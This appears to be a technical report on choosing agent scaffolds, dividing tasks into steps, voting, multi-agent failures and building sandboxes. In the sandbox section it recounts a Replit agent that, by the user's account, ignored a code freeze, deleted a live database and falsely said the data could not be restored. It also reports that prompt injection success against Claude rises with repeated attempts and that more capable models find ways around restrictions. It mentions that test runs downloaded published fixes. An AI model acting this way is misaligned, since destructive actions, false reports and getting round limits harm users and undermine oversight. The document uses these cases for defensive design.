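To help an operator pick one scaffold for several models, the researchers combine the two measures. They count a run's score only if the run was valid, then express each scaffold's result as a percentage of the best one for that model and benchmark. OpenCode averages 87, Pi CLI 77, Codex CLI 74 and DeepAgents 64. OpenCode stays first if any one model or benchmark is left out. An operator who chose a scaffold from two models' results and used it with the third would have picked OpenCode every time and lost at most 2.7 points on this scale. That makes OpenCode a reasonable first candidate for similar models, but Codex CLI was the best choice on LOCA-Bench for all four models.

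### Why measurements of the effect disagree

*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects published scores from cases where the same model ran on the same benchmark with two different scaffolds. The typical gap was about 16 points, twice the largest gap that Vats and Golev measured.

| | Donahue | Vats and Golev |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 64 same-model pairs from nine benchmarks | Two models, three scaffolds, 50 terminal tasks |
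| Scaffolds | Often one built for the benchmark against a general one | Three general coding agents |
| Instructions | Whatever came with each scaffold | Largely identical, with a shared guide to the work |
| Limits | Whatever the published runs used | 15 minutes per run, and 40 turns for two of the three |
| Difference in score | Median 15.6 points, maximum 48 | 0 to 8 points |
| Difference in cost | Only weakly related to the difference in score | Up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task |

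The choice of scaffolds could account for much of the disagreement. In 36 of Donahue's pairs, one scaffold was specialised for the benchmark and the other was general, and the specialised one scored higher in 34. The median gap between paired scaffolds was 31 points on a small software-repair benchmark, where such pairings were common, but only 8 on a web benchmark, where designs had become similar. Vats and Golev compared three products meant for the same work and gave them nearly the same instructions, which removed one of the usual differences between scaffolds.

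Donahue's method also enlarges the gaps. For some benchmarks, it compares each model's lowest-scoring scaffold with its highest-scoring one, using a single published score for each. Because scores vary by chance, even equally good scaffolds would show a gap. Liu and Han cite work by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus in which scores from ten repeats of the same setup differed by as much as 6 points.

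Vats and Golev, however, had too few tasks to rule out large differences. One task is worth 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for their 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18. OpenCode also had no turn limit, which may have affected the results. A 40-turn limit would have cut short 12% to 29% of its runs, although most of those were failing anyway.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set out hypotheses in advance and ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was a simple loop, the second had the model act as planner, actor and rater, and the third had it write a plan before starting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy ranged from 56% with the simple loop to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. For GPT-5.5, scaffolds differed by only 4 to 6 points. Claude's 28-point gap may overstate the importance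 of the loop's structure, because the simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor. The gap also excludes runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's API, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points.

Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most comparisons lack. They tested seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 hard repairs, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did a change of scaffold, while a change of model affected 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were no more than 5 points. Two scaffolds were almost level on the first run, 3.4 points apart on the second (statistically significant), and not reliably different over both, so the second run alone would have been misleading.

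Those 45 repairs are the same tasks as SWE-bench-45, and the two studies' results are similar where they overlap. Qwen3.6 with OpenCode solved 24% of the tasks in one study and 22% in the other, so the 32-point gap for MiniMax doesn't come from an unusual set of tasks. That gap involves Codex CLI, which Liu and Han did not test, and a pairing in which 29% of runs failed to finish validly. The evidence suggests that popular coding scaffolds usually perform about equally well on software repair, but that a few pairings do very badly and a model's general ability does little to predict which ones.

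A faulty adapter between a scaffold and a benchmark can also make the scaffold look bad. In a comparison by Zheng, Han and colleagues, which Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19% with a minimal adapter and 73% with a complete one.

### What a scaffold costs

An agent's bill depends heavily on how often it resends the same text, and each step usually resends the whole conversation. If the fixed instructions take *P* tokens and each step adds *g* more, a run of *N* steps sends about *NP* + *gN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens without compaction. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a scaffold with short instructions can still be expensive if it makes the agent take more steps.

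With DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, Liu and Han recorded an average of 104 steps with Claude Code and 141 with mini-SWE-agent. If each step added 500 tokens, the formula would give 4.4 million tokens for Claude Code and 5.0 million for mini-SWE-agent, despite its much shorter instructions. Mini-SWE-agent did use the most tokens with that model. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so the cost grows more slowly than the token count.

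The model affects the difference in cost between scaffolds as much as it affects the difference in scores. On the hard repairs, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code was the most expensive scaffold with GLM and solved 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each solved task cost three times as much with Claude Code as with OpenCode.

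The 40-fold difference that Vats and Golev report is probably due in part to how tokens were counted. Their figures for Goose, the scaffold with the lowest total, come to about 13,000 tokens per run with one model, or little more than 700 per turn. mini-SWE-agent's instructions alone take more than that, so Goose's total may have left out text that the other scaffolds counted. The difference between OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, whose logs gave fuller token counts, was less than twofold.

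Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which also supplied most of Donahue's pairs. On a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, they found cases in which a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as a general one for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so a saving of this size would equal two years of progress. When they controlled for price and benchmark, the scaffold also explained more of the variation in accuracy than the model did. These results are relative to one general scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code, and they note that a weaker baseline would have made the other scaffolds look better. They also warn that the specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to do as well elsewhere.

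A more expensive scaffold can sometimes save money by making a cheaper model good enough. *GVS5H* (2026) describes a scaffold in which a manager makes a plan, assigns up to ten rounds of work and finishes the answer. The paper reports that this cost roughly three times as much as a single call to the same model, but that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with the manager did at least as well on coding problems as a single call to Claude Fable 5, at a tenth of the price.

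### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often does, at least on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it receives only what the scaffold passes on, so the scaffold still determines how soon it can detect them.

They tested this with three models that had similar leaderboard scores, on 100 software repairs with two runs of each. The simplest scaffold had no context compression, retries or checks. A second added context compression, a smaller set of tool descriptions and retries after tool failures. The fullest also had self-checks, output validation, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier checkpoint. Going from the simplest scaffold to the fullest raised the models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points,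 while changing the model within one scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

That ratio reflects the selection as much as agents in general, since Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose similar models and very different scaffolds. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, the choice of model mattered more. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. The evidence for a gain from the fullest scaffold is stronger, because all three models improved with it. An operator whose scaffold lacks retries and checks may well gain more from adding them than from switching to another model of the same class.

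The opposing view is that developers will train models to do most of what scaffolds do now. Some of this has already happened. As the experiments with running totals showed, models that reason before answering have less need for a scaffold that removes their earlier errors from the context. On the software repairs that Lewis tested, shortening old results no longer helped once context windows were larger. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard repairs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. If a strong model needs only a command line, elaborate tools and planning prompts may add cost without any benefit.

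The evidence that scaffolds matter less as models improve is mixed. Starace expected the most capable models to depend least on the scaffold, and this was true of the Claude models on easier questions. On harder questions, the gap between scaffolds was 26 points for Haiku, the smallest Claude model tested, and 28 for Opus, the largest. Donahue also found no decline in the effect of scaffolds as models became more capable, but the newest model in Donahue's collection dates from October 2025. Zhang, Xu and colleagues add that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than removing them.

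Training could also tie a model more closely to one scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a developer can train its model inside its own scaffold and adjust the two together, though they have no direct evidence that Anthropic benefits from this. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, whose work Liu and Han cite, found that models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. If such training became common, elaborate scaffolds might help less in general, and a poor match between model and scaffold might hurt performance more.

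Both sides are probably right about different parts of the scaffold. Training can reduce the need for planning prompts, reminders and specialised editing tools, but it can't replace the parts that enforce a spending limit, block forbidden actions or record the run, because a model only produces text. Over time, an operator should expect to remove some of the parts that help the model and keep the ones that impose limits or record the run.

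### A selection procedure

1. Start with control. Leave out any scaffold that cannot enforce the deployment's permissions, stop a run at a set number of steps, time or cost, and save complete trajectories. A higher score does not make up for a missing limit.

2. Draw up a shortlist of two or three. Useful candidates are the model developer's own scaffold, a minimal one, and one that has worked well with several models. How much structure the task itself needs is a separate decision.

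3. Run about 20 real tasks a few times each, and record the valid completion rate and token use as well as the score. Read several trajectories, including valid runs that used surprisingly few tokens. If many runs fail to finish, check the connection and the length limits before rejecting the scaffold.

4. Compare the remaining scaffolds on the same tasks, with the same permissions and limits, and run each at least twice. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han calculate that a real difference of 13 points would go undetected about half the time, while 445 tasks would reveal a 5-point difference four times in five. Keep the answers out of reach, too. In their early runs with web access, 71% of trials with the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix.

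5. If two scaffolds differ no more than two runs of the same scaffold, choose by cost and by the kind of failure. Divide the total cost of all runs, including failures, by the number of successes. Then consider what a failure costs. Paying $2 more per run to prevent one failure in ten is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than $20.

6. Record the exact versions and settings of the model and the scaffold, and repeat the comparison whenever either changes. Popular scaffolds release more than two updates a day, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues, also cited by Liu and Han, found that 35 successive releases of one scaffold nearly doubled token use without a significant gain in score.

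When the model changes, the operator should retest every scaffold on the shortlist, not only the one in use, because even a minor model update can change how the scaffolds rank. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenCode solved 19 of the 45 hard repairs, the fewest of the three scaffolds Liu and Han tested. With its replacement, V4.1 Flash, OpenCode solved 27 in each of two runs, the most of the three. The smallest useful test runs the old and new models in two scaffolds each, which can also help locate the cause of a failure.

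## Dividing the task into steps

*Task decomposition* means dividing a job into smaller steps, each with its own goal and often its own check. Smaller steps are easier to get right and to check. But every extra step adds a *handoff*, where work or information passes from one step, agent or program to the next and some of it can be lost. The operator has to decide how small to make the steps, and whether to set them in advance or let the model choose them.

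Suppose a company wants a quarterly report on why its spending on suppliers has changed, and an agent needs twenty steps to produce it. The agent has to collect the invoices, convert currencies, match each invoice to a purchase order, total the spending in each category, investigate the largest changes and write up the findings.

### Forms of decomposition

In a *fixed workflow*, the operator writes down the steps and their order, and the scaffold calls the model for each one. This suits the first half of the report, because collecting, converting and matching invoices works the same way every quarter. The operator can write a check for each step and use ordinary code where a step has only one right answer, such as converting euros to dollars. But a workflow can't respond to events the operator didn't foresee, such as two suppliers merging mid-quarter. Reid and colleagues therefore don't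 count a workflow on its own as an agent.

A *plan that the model writes itself* suits work whose steps depend on what the agent finds. If freight spending has risen by 40%, the cause might be a fuel surcharge, a new route or duplicate invoices, and each would need a different investigation. But the plan may be poor. Reid and colleagues list long-range planning among the areas where agents struggle most, because there is no right answer to check a plan against. The scaffold can at least confirm that the plan includes every required step before the agent starts.

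The agent can also delegate to *subagents*, other agents that it starts, each with its own context. Running subagents in sequence works well when stages need different tools or permissions. For example, a subagent that cleans the invoice data doesn't need email access, and the one that writes the report doesn't need thousands of raw invoices. Running subagents in parallel works well for pieces that don't affect each other, such as separate investigations of freight, packaging and energy costs. It works badly if the subagents change the same records, since two of them might move the same invoice into different categories.

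Most jobs need a mixture. Here the operator could use a fixed workflow up to the category totals, then start one subagent for each large change and let each plan its own investigation.

### Checks, retries and handoffs

If each of the twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole report comes out right only 36% of the time. Now suppose the scaffold checks each result, catches 80% of the errors and allows one retry. A step then succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if the check catches the error and the retry is right:

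0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

At 98.8% per step, all twenty succeed about 79% of the time.

This assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. If retries succeed only half the time, perhaps because the model misreads the invoice the same way again, each step succeeds 97% of the time and the whole report 54%. The calculation also assumes that the check never rejects correct work. If it wrongly rejects one correct result in ten, and the scaffold accepts whatever the retry produces, the 79% falls to about 71%.

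Information can also be lost in the handoffs between steps. Suppose an early step establishes that one supplier's prices already include tax, but the summary it passes on leaves this out. A later step then adds the tax again. Its arithmetic is right, so a check on that step alone may find nothing wrong. If each of the 19 handoffs has a 2% chance of losing necessary information, the chance of a correct report falls from 79% to 53.5%. Halving that 2% chance would raise it to 65%, while improving the check so that it catches 90% of errors would raise it only to 59%. Passing on the full record, or a link to it, may therefore help this operator more than a better check.

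Merging some steps also reduces the number of handoffs. The next table shows the same check and single retry applied to larger pieces of work.

| Number of pieces | Original steps in each | Success with perfect handoffs | Success if each handoff fails 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 79% | 54% |
| 10 | 2 | 76% | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 72% | 66% |
| 2 | 10 | 63% | 61% |
| 1 | 20 | 54% | 54% |

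The smallest steps are best if handoffs are perfect, but if they are imperfect, a medium size is best and dividing the job into twenty steps does no better than leaving it whole. In the table, the check is assumed to work equally well on pieces of every size, which favors large pieces. The best number of steps for a real job depends on that job's error rates.

### When voting helps

When there is no good way to check a step, the scaffold can run it several times and take the most common answer. If three attempts are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is 95%, that is 99.3% per step, or 86% for all twenty steps, which is higher than with the check and retry. If all three attempts always make the same mistakes, the majority is right with probability *p*, so the operator pays three times as much with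 no gain in reliability.

Real votes can come close to this worst case. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which examines trading signals from language models, calculates that a majority vote of three calls would have been right 64.9% of the time if errors were independent. The vote was actually right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single call.

A common measure of this problem is the effective number of votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), even a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten. *Model Capability Dominates* also rejects the remedy of prompting the model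 to use a different strategy in each attempt.

Voting can still work when voters' errors are correlated. *Odds Law* proves that a large enough majority vote still reaches the right answer if, whatever the shared influence, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Voting becomes harmful on questions where the shared influence makes most voters wrong. Suppose a supplier dates an invoice 03/04, meaning 3 April, but the model reads it as 4 March four times out of five. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to choose March and put the invoice in the wrong quarter.

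Using different models helps less than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families and found that it provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully beat its best member, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

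Choosing the best answer instead of the most popular one, as that last result might suggest, cannot help when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines this limit with 67 models. They almost never all failed on the same multiple-choice question, but on open-ended mathematics and code they did so far more often than the correlation between pairs of models predicted. Most agent work is open-ended too. For the ambiguous date, a delivery record would settle the question better than any number of extra votes.

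### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for dividing a task into very small steps. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier work it cites, leading models that tried to write out a whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks, then failed almost completely as the number grew.

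Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. The call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

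1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step. The system used a lead of three and made every move correctly.

Small steps matter here because the scaffold can compare single moves but not long sequences. Two attempts at a long sequence will rarely match exactly, because each contains its own mistakes. By the paper's formula, giving each call 10,000 moves at the same error rate would cost more than 10,000 times as much as giving it one move.

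Several features of the puzzle made this possible:

- Every prompt contained a strategy that was known to work. The calls had to carry it out, which is a different ability from devising it.
- The researchers knew in advance what a step was. Finding a good decomposition for an unfamiliar task remains an open problem.
- The position of the disks and the previous move contained everything the next call needed, so the handoffs lost nothing and the context never filled with old errors.
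- Two answers either matched exactly or did not. Two explanations of why freight costs rose could use different words and still agree.
- The errors were nearly independent. When the team ran the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, no step went wrong both times.

Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. The scaffold reduced shared errors by discarding any answer that was too long or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Using software to repair badly formatted answers, instead of discarding them, left more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

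Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to test long execution. But operators are often better off using code for a step with a known procedure and a single right answer. In the supplier report, voting on single steps would best suit a task like reading the total from a scanned invoice, which needs a model but produces answers that are easy to compare. Investigating the freight increase shares almost none of the features that helped with the puzzle.

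### How much structure to impose

*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) models when adding more structure starts to hurt performance. It divides the structure a scaffold imposes into a *workflow*, which is the sequence of subgoals, and *guidance*, which makes some actions more likely while the agent pursues each subgoal. In this model, a run succeeds if the right answer is still reachable after every stage. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances that each stage keeps the right answer reachable.

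**Subgoals and ability.** A subgoal should ask for about as much progress as the agent can reliably make in the actions it has. The paper's upper limit on success is

exp(−Σ[*η* + max(0, *ρ* − ln *M*)])

where the sum runs over all stages. Here *η* is the cost of having a stage at all, *ρ* measures the mismatch between the subgoal and the progress the agent can make, and *M* is the number of actions allowed. More attempts can compensate for a small mismatch but not a large one.

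A simulation without a language model shows why subgoals fail when they are too large or too small. A simple program had to reach 100 by adding numbers, using at most four additions to get within two of each subgoal. One version, which added between 5 and 11 at a time, could never reach a subgoal of 50 because four additions come to 44 at most. With subgoals of 5, its typical addition of 8 overshot by three. In the supplier report, "explain the change in spending" might be too large a subgoal, while "open the next invoice" might interrupt an agent that would otherwise process the whole folder with one command.

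Guidance adds an amount Γ to the log-odds of getting through a stage. Γ is positive if the guidance favours actions that keep success possible, and negative if it favours actions that rule it out. Stronger guidance makes either effect larger. For example, an instruction to explain every price increase helps if the records contain the reasons, but encourages the agent to make up reasons if they don't.

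The researchers tested this by asking a model to analyse charts from partial data, without the image. As they increased the number of rules unsuited to the limited evidence, to a maximum of ten, the share of analyses containing unsupported claims rose from 20% to nearly 90%. With rules that required the model to respect the limits of the data, the share stayed near 35%. Each figure comes from at most 18 analyses graded by another model, so only the large rise is convincing.

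An operator can also impose the early steps and leave the rest to the agent, which the paper calls *partial harnessing*. Each imposed step shortens the remaining job but adds another place to fail. A step is worth adding only if it reduces the risk in the rest of the job by more than the risk it introduces. If each imposed step in the supplier report succeeds 97% of the time, each must reduce the risk in the rest of the job by enough to outweigh its own 3% chance of failure.

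| Steps imposed | Agent completes the rest | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 68% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 86% | 76% |

On the paper's logarithmic scale, each imposed step adds a risk of −ln(0.97), or 0.030. The third step reduces the remaining risk by ln(0.84/0.80), or 0.049, so it is worth adding. The fourth reduces it by only 0.024, so the operator should stop at three. A more capable agent would have less risk to remove and would usually need fewer imposed steps. The rule can fail if a later step changes how the agent handles earlier ones, in which case the operator has to test different numbers of steps directly.

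The experiments on real tasks support the general idea better than they support the exact numbers. On 32 terminal tasks, one model wrote workflows of one to ten steps and another, GLM-5, carried them out. The success rate rose until six steps and then fell. But GLM-5 ran each task only once at each length, so a single task moved the result by about three percentage points, and the true peak could easily be at five or seven steps.

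The evidence for partial harnessing with a real model is a single case, in which an agent had to write a scheduler that groups requests to a language model. The agent finished when it was given only the first three steps and planned the rest itself. When it was given a detailed workflow for the whole task, it kept revising intermediate decisions and never reached a solution. The model, GLM-5, already had an 80% success rate on this task in published results, so one success and one failure could be chance. An operator can easily test the idea by deleting the last few steps of a workflow and running both versions several times.

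### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an *independent* team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In a *centralised* team, a lead agent assigns and checks the work. In a *decentralised* team, agents debate with each other. In a *hybrid* team, there is a lead agent, but the other agents can also message each other directly. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

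| Work | Single agent's success | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
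| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide because one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations, and the lead agent combined what they found. In the game, a single agent crafted an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The supplier report contains both kinds of work. Investigating freight and energy separately resembles the financial tasks, while matching invoices and then correcting the totals is closer to the game.

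Teams also took more turns, with centralised teams averaging 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3, compared with 7.2 for single agents. The total budget was fixed, so each team member had a smaller share to work with. An operator who gives every subagent a full budget might get better results than these, but would spend more.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is a reasonable warning, but the evidence for the threshold is weak. It rests on a statistical term that measures how the benefit of extra agents changes with the single agent's success rate, and that term was no longer significant once they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The term that stayed significant shows, less surprisingly, that teams also tend to do well on work that single agents do well. On the office tasks, a decentralised team beat a single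 agent that already succeeded 63% of the time, contrary to the 45% rule. The researchers' full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but those came from the same six benchmarks, so it may do worse on other work.

They also report that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work caused by poor coordination, based on the tokens in each run, rather than how much more often the teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. These results do not count against voting, because the independent teams' outputs were joined together without any comparison.

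### How divided work fails

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types, a classification known as MAST. The types fall into three groups. Problems in the system's design include repeating steps, losing earlier conversation, and not recognising when to stop. Problems between agents include ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for missing information, and stating one action but taking another. Problems with checking include stopping too early and wrongly confirming a bad result.

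Single agents have these problems too. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classification to 310 runs in which an agent investigated faults in IT systems. The agent was built with Codex and run with three models.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
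| Types of failure per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Lost earlier conversation | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Some of the failures on the list did little harm. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs repeated steps, often for good reason, just as an engineer checks a measurement again after a repair. An operator who tried to remove all repetition might make this agent worse. Stopping too early and not knowing when to stop were much more closely associated with failed runs.

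For Gemini, wrongly confirming a result was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call this flaw fatal in one part of the article and recoverable in another, so its exact importance is unclear. These comparisons are only correlations, since a hard fault could cause both a poor check and a failed run. Their recommendation to require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before the agent can finish is still sensible.

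They also report that in earlier experiments, better prompts improved results by at most about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as adding a summarising agent or stricter rules for stopping, improved them by up to 53%. Those figures come from other systems, so they don't predict how much the IT agent would improve.

Handoffs between agents can also cause failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents that worked in sequence to forecast events. On one question, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. On another, agents criticised each other's forecasts and eliminated a minority view that was correct. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep private information. Some also appear in MAST,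 such as delegating work without using the result. Distorting the scope of a job when passing it on is a more specific form of another MAST failure, disobeying the task's specification. A few have no counterpart in MAST, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

### Signs that the division is wrong

**A step is too large** if runs often reach their turn limit during it, or if repeated attempts at it fail in different places. Another sign is a check that can reject the result but can't show which part to redo. In the supplier report, the operator might split "reconcile the accounts" into two steps, matching the invoices and explaining the ones that don't match, and check the number of unmatched invoices between them.

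**Steps are too small** if the agents spend more turns reading instructions and reporting progress than doing the work. They may look up the same facts at every step, or keep revising an intermediate result that was already good enough. Merging two neighbouring steps is a quick test. If the success rate stays the same and the cost falls, the boundary between them was not helping.

**Steps are badly joined** if each one passes its own check but the final report is wrong. The trajectory may show the agent guessing at something an earlier step had established, or a subagent's findings may be missing from the final answer. To confirm this, the operator can write a complete handoff and rerun only the later step several times. If it succeeds much more often, changing the size of the steps won't help. The scaffold should instead have a required field for the missing information, such as whether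 prices include tax, and should not start the next step until that field is filled.

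## Building the sandbox and testing that it holds

A check between steps can reject a wrong result, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent or restore a file it has deleted. The sandbox limits the damage such a mistake can do. For the supplier report, the agent needs to read this quarter's invoices and write to one report folder. It doesn't need the payroll files on the same server, so the sandbox should block access to them.

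File limits set which folders the agent can read and which it can change. Network limits set which addresses it can contact. Limits on processor time and memory stop a runaway program from slowing down other work or running up a bill. The sandbox also controls *credentials*, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent act on other systems. These need particular care because a command sent to a remote database can do damage outside the sandbox.

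File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, points out that an agent with an open network could send out any private file it can read. An agent with unrestricted file access could get around the network limit.

### Rules in the prompt and limits in software

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, prompt instructions and training affect what an agent tends to do, while the environment determines what it is able to do. A sandbox can therefore block a command that instructions and training can only make less likely.

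That tendency can be strong and still fail over many attempts. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. An agent that reads thousands of outside documents a month gives attackers many attempts. A read-only database login blocks write commands no matter how many are sent.

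A case from July 2025 shows the risk of relying on an instruction alone to restrain an agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit and had told it to freeze all changes. By Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted the live database anyway, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate development and production databases automatically. With that separation in place, the agent might still have ignored the freeze, but the same command would have destroyed only test data.

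Software can enforce a limit only if someone defines it exactly. It can block writes to a folder, but it can't stop an agent with permission to write a report from writing a bad or misleading one. Prompt rules are still the main way to ask for good judgement. An operator should enforce a rule in software when even one violation would be unacceptable, and also mention the limit in the prompt so the agent doesn't waste turns on actions that will fail.

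Listing what an agent may do is safer than listing what it may not. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unanticipated ways around restrictions. A list of forbidden actions therefore becomes less dependable as models improve, because it covers only the routes its author foresaw.

### Process restrictions, containers and virtual machines

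The *kernel* is the core of an operating system, and every program has to go through it to open a file or a network connection. Types of isolation differ mainly in how much of the kernel the agent's programs share with the rest of the machine.

*Process restrictions* are the lightest type. The agent's programs run directly on the user's computer, and the kernel blocks any request outside a list of permitted folders and connections. The restrictions also apply to any script or program that the agent's commands start. A *container* gives the agent's programs their own view of the files, processes and network, but the programs normally still use the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the host. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. It is the strongest of the three because a program that takes control of the simulated computer still has to get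 past the software running the virtual machine.

Anthropic uses all three, in products for different users.

| | Process restrictions | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code, for software developers | Code execution in the Claude chat service | Claude Cowork, for general office work |
| Where it runs | The developer's computer | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer |
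| Overhead | Very little | Starting a container | Starting a whole operating system |
| What an error can damage | The project folder | Temporary files, which last for one session | The folders the user has shared |
| Main drawback | The user has to understand commands to approve exceptions | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | Company security software can't see inside |

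A sandbox's default settings matter as much as its type. By default, Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes outside the project folder and denies network access, but it lets the agent read much more of the computer. An operator who keeps keys or customer records on the same computer should also block the agent from reading the folders that contain them.

Stronger isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable and the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so the agent could still respond after a crash. Administrators can export event logs from Cowork to make up for the lost visibility, though Anthropic acknowledges that the logs don't replace live monitoring.

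Operators rarely need to build any of this themselves. Anthropic found that established virtual machines and containers held up, and that the parts that failed were ones it had written around them. Strong isolation also doesn't make up for excessive permissions. An agent in a virtual machine can still delete production records if its login allows it to.

### Approval prompts and how people use them

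The alternative to isolation is to ask a person before each risky action. Claude Code started this way. It could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run most commands or use the network. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. This decline in attention is known as *approval fatigue*.

The 93% approval rate alone doesn't show that people were careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved the same share. A reviewer who approved 93% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but would stop only 7% of the dangerous ones. Planting a few wrong proposals, as described earlier, would distinguish careful review from random approval.

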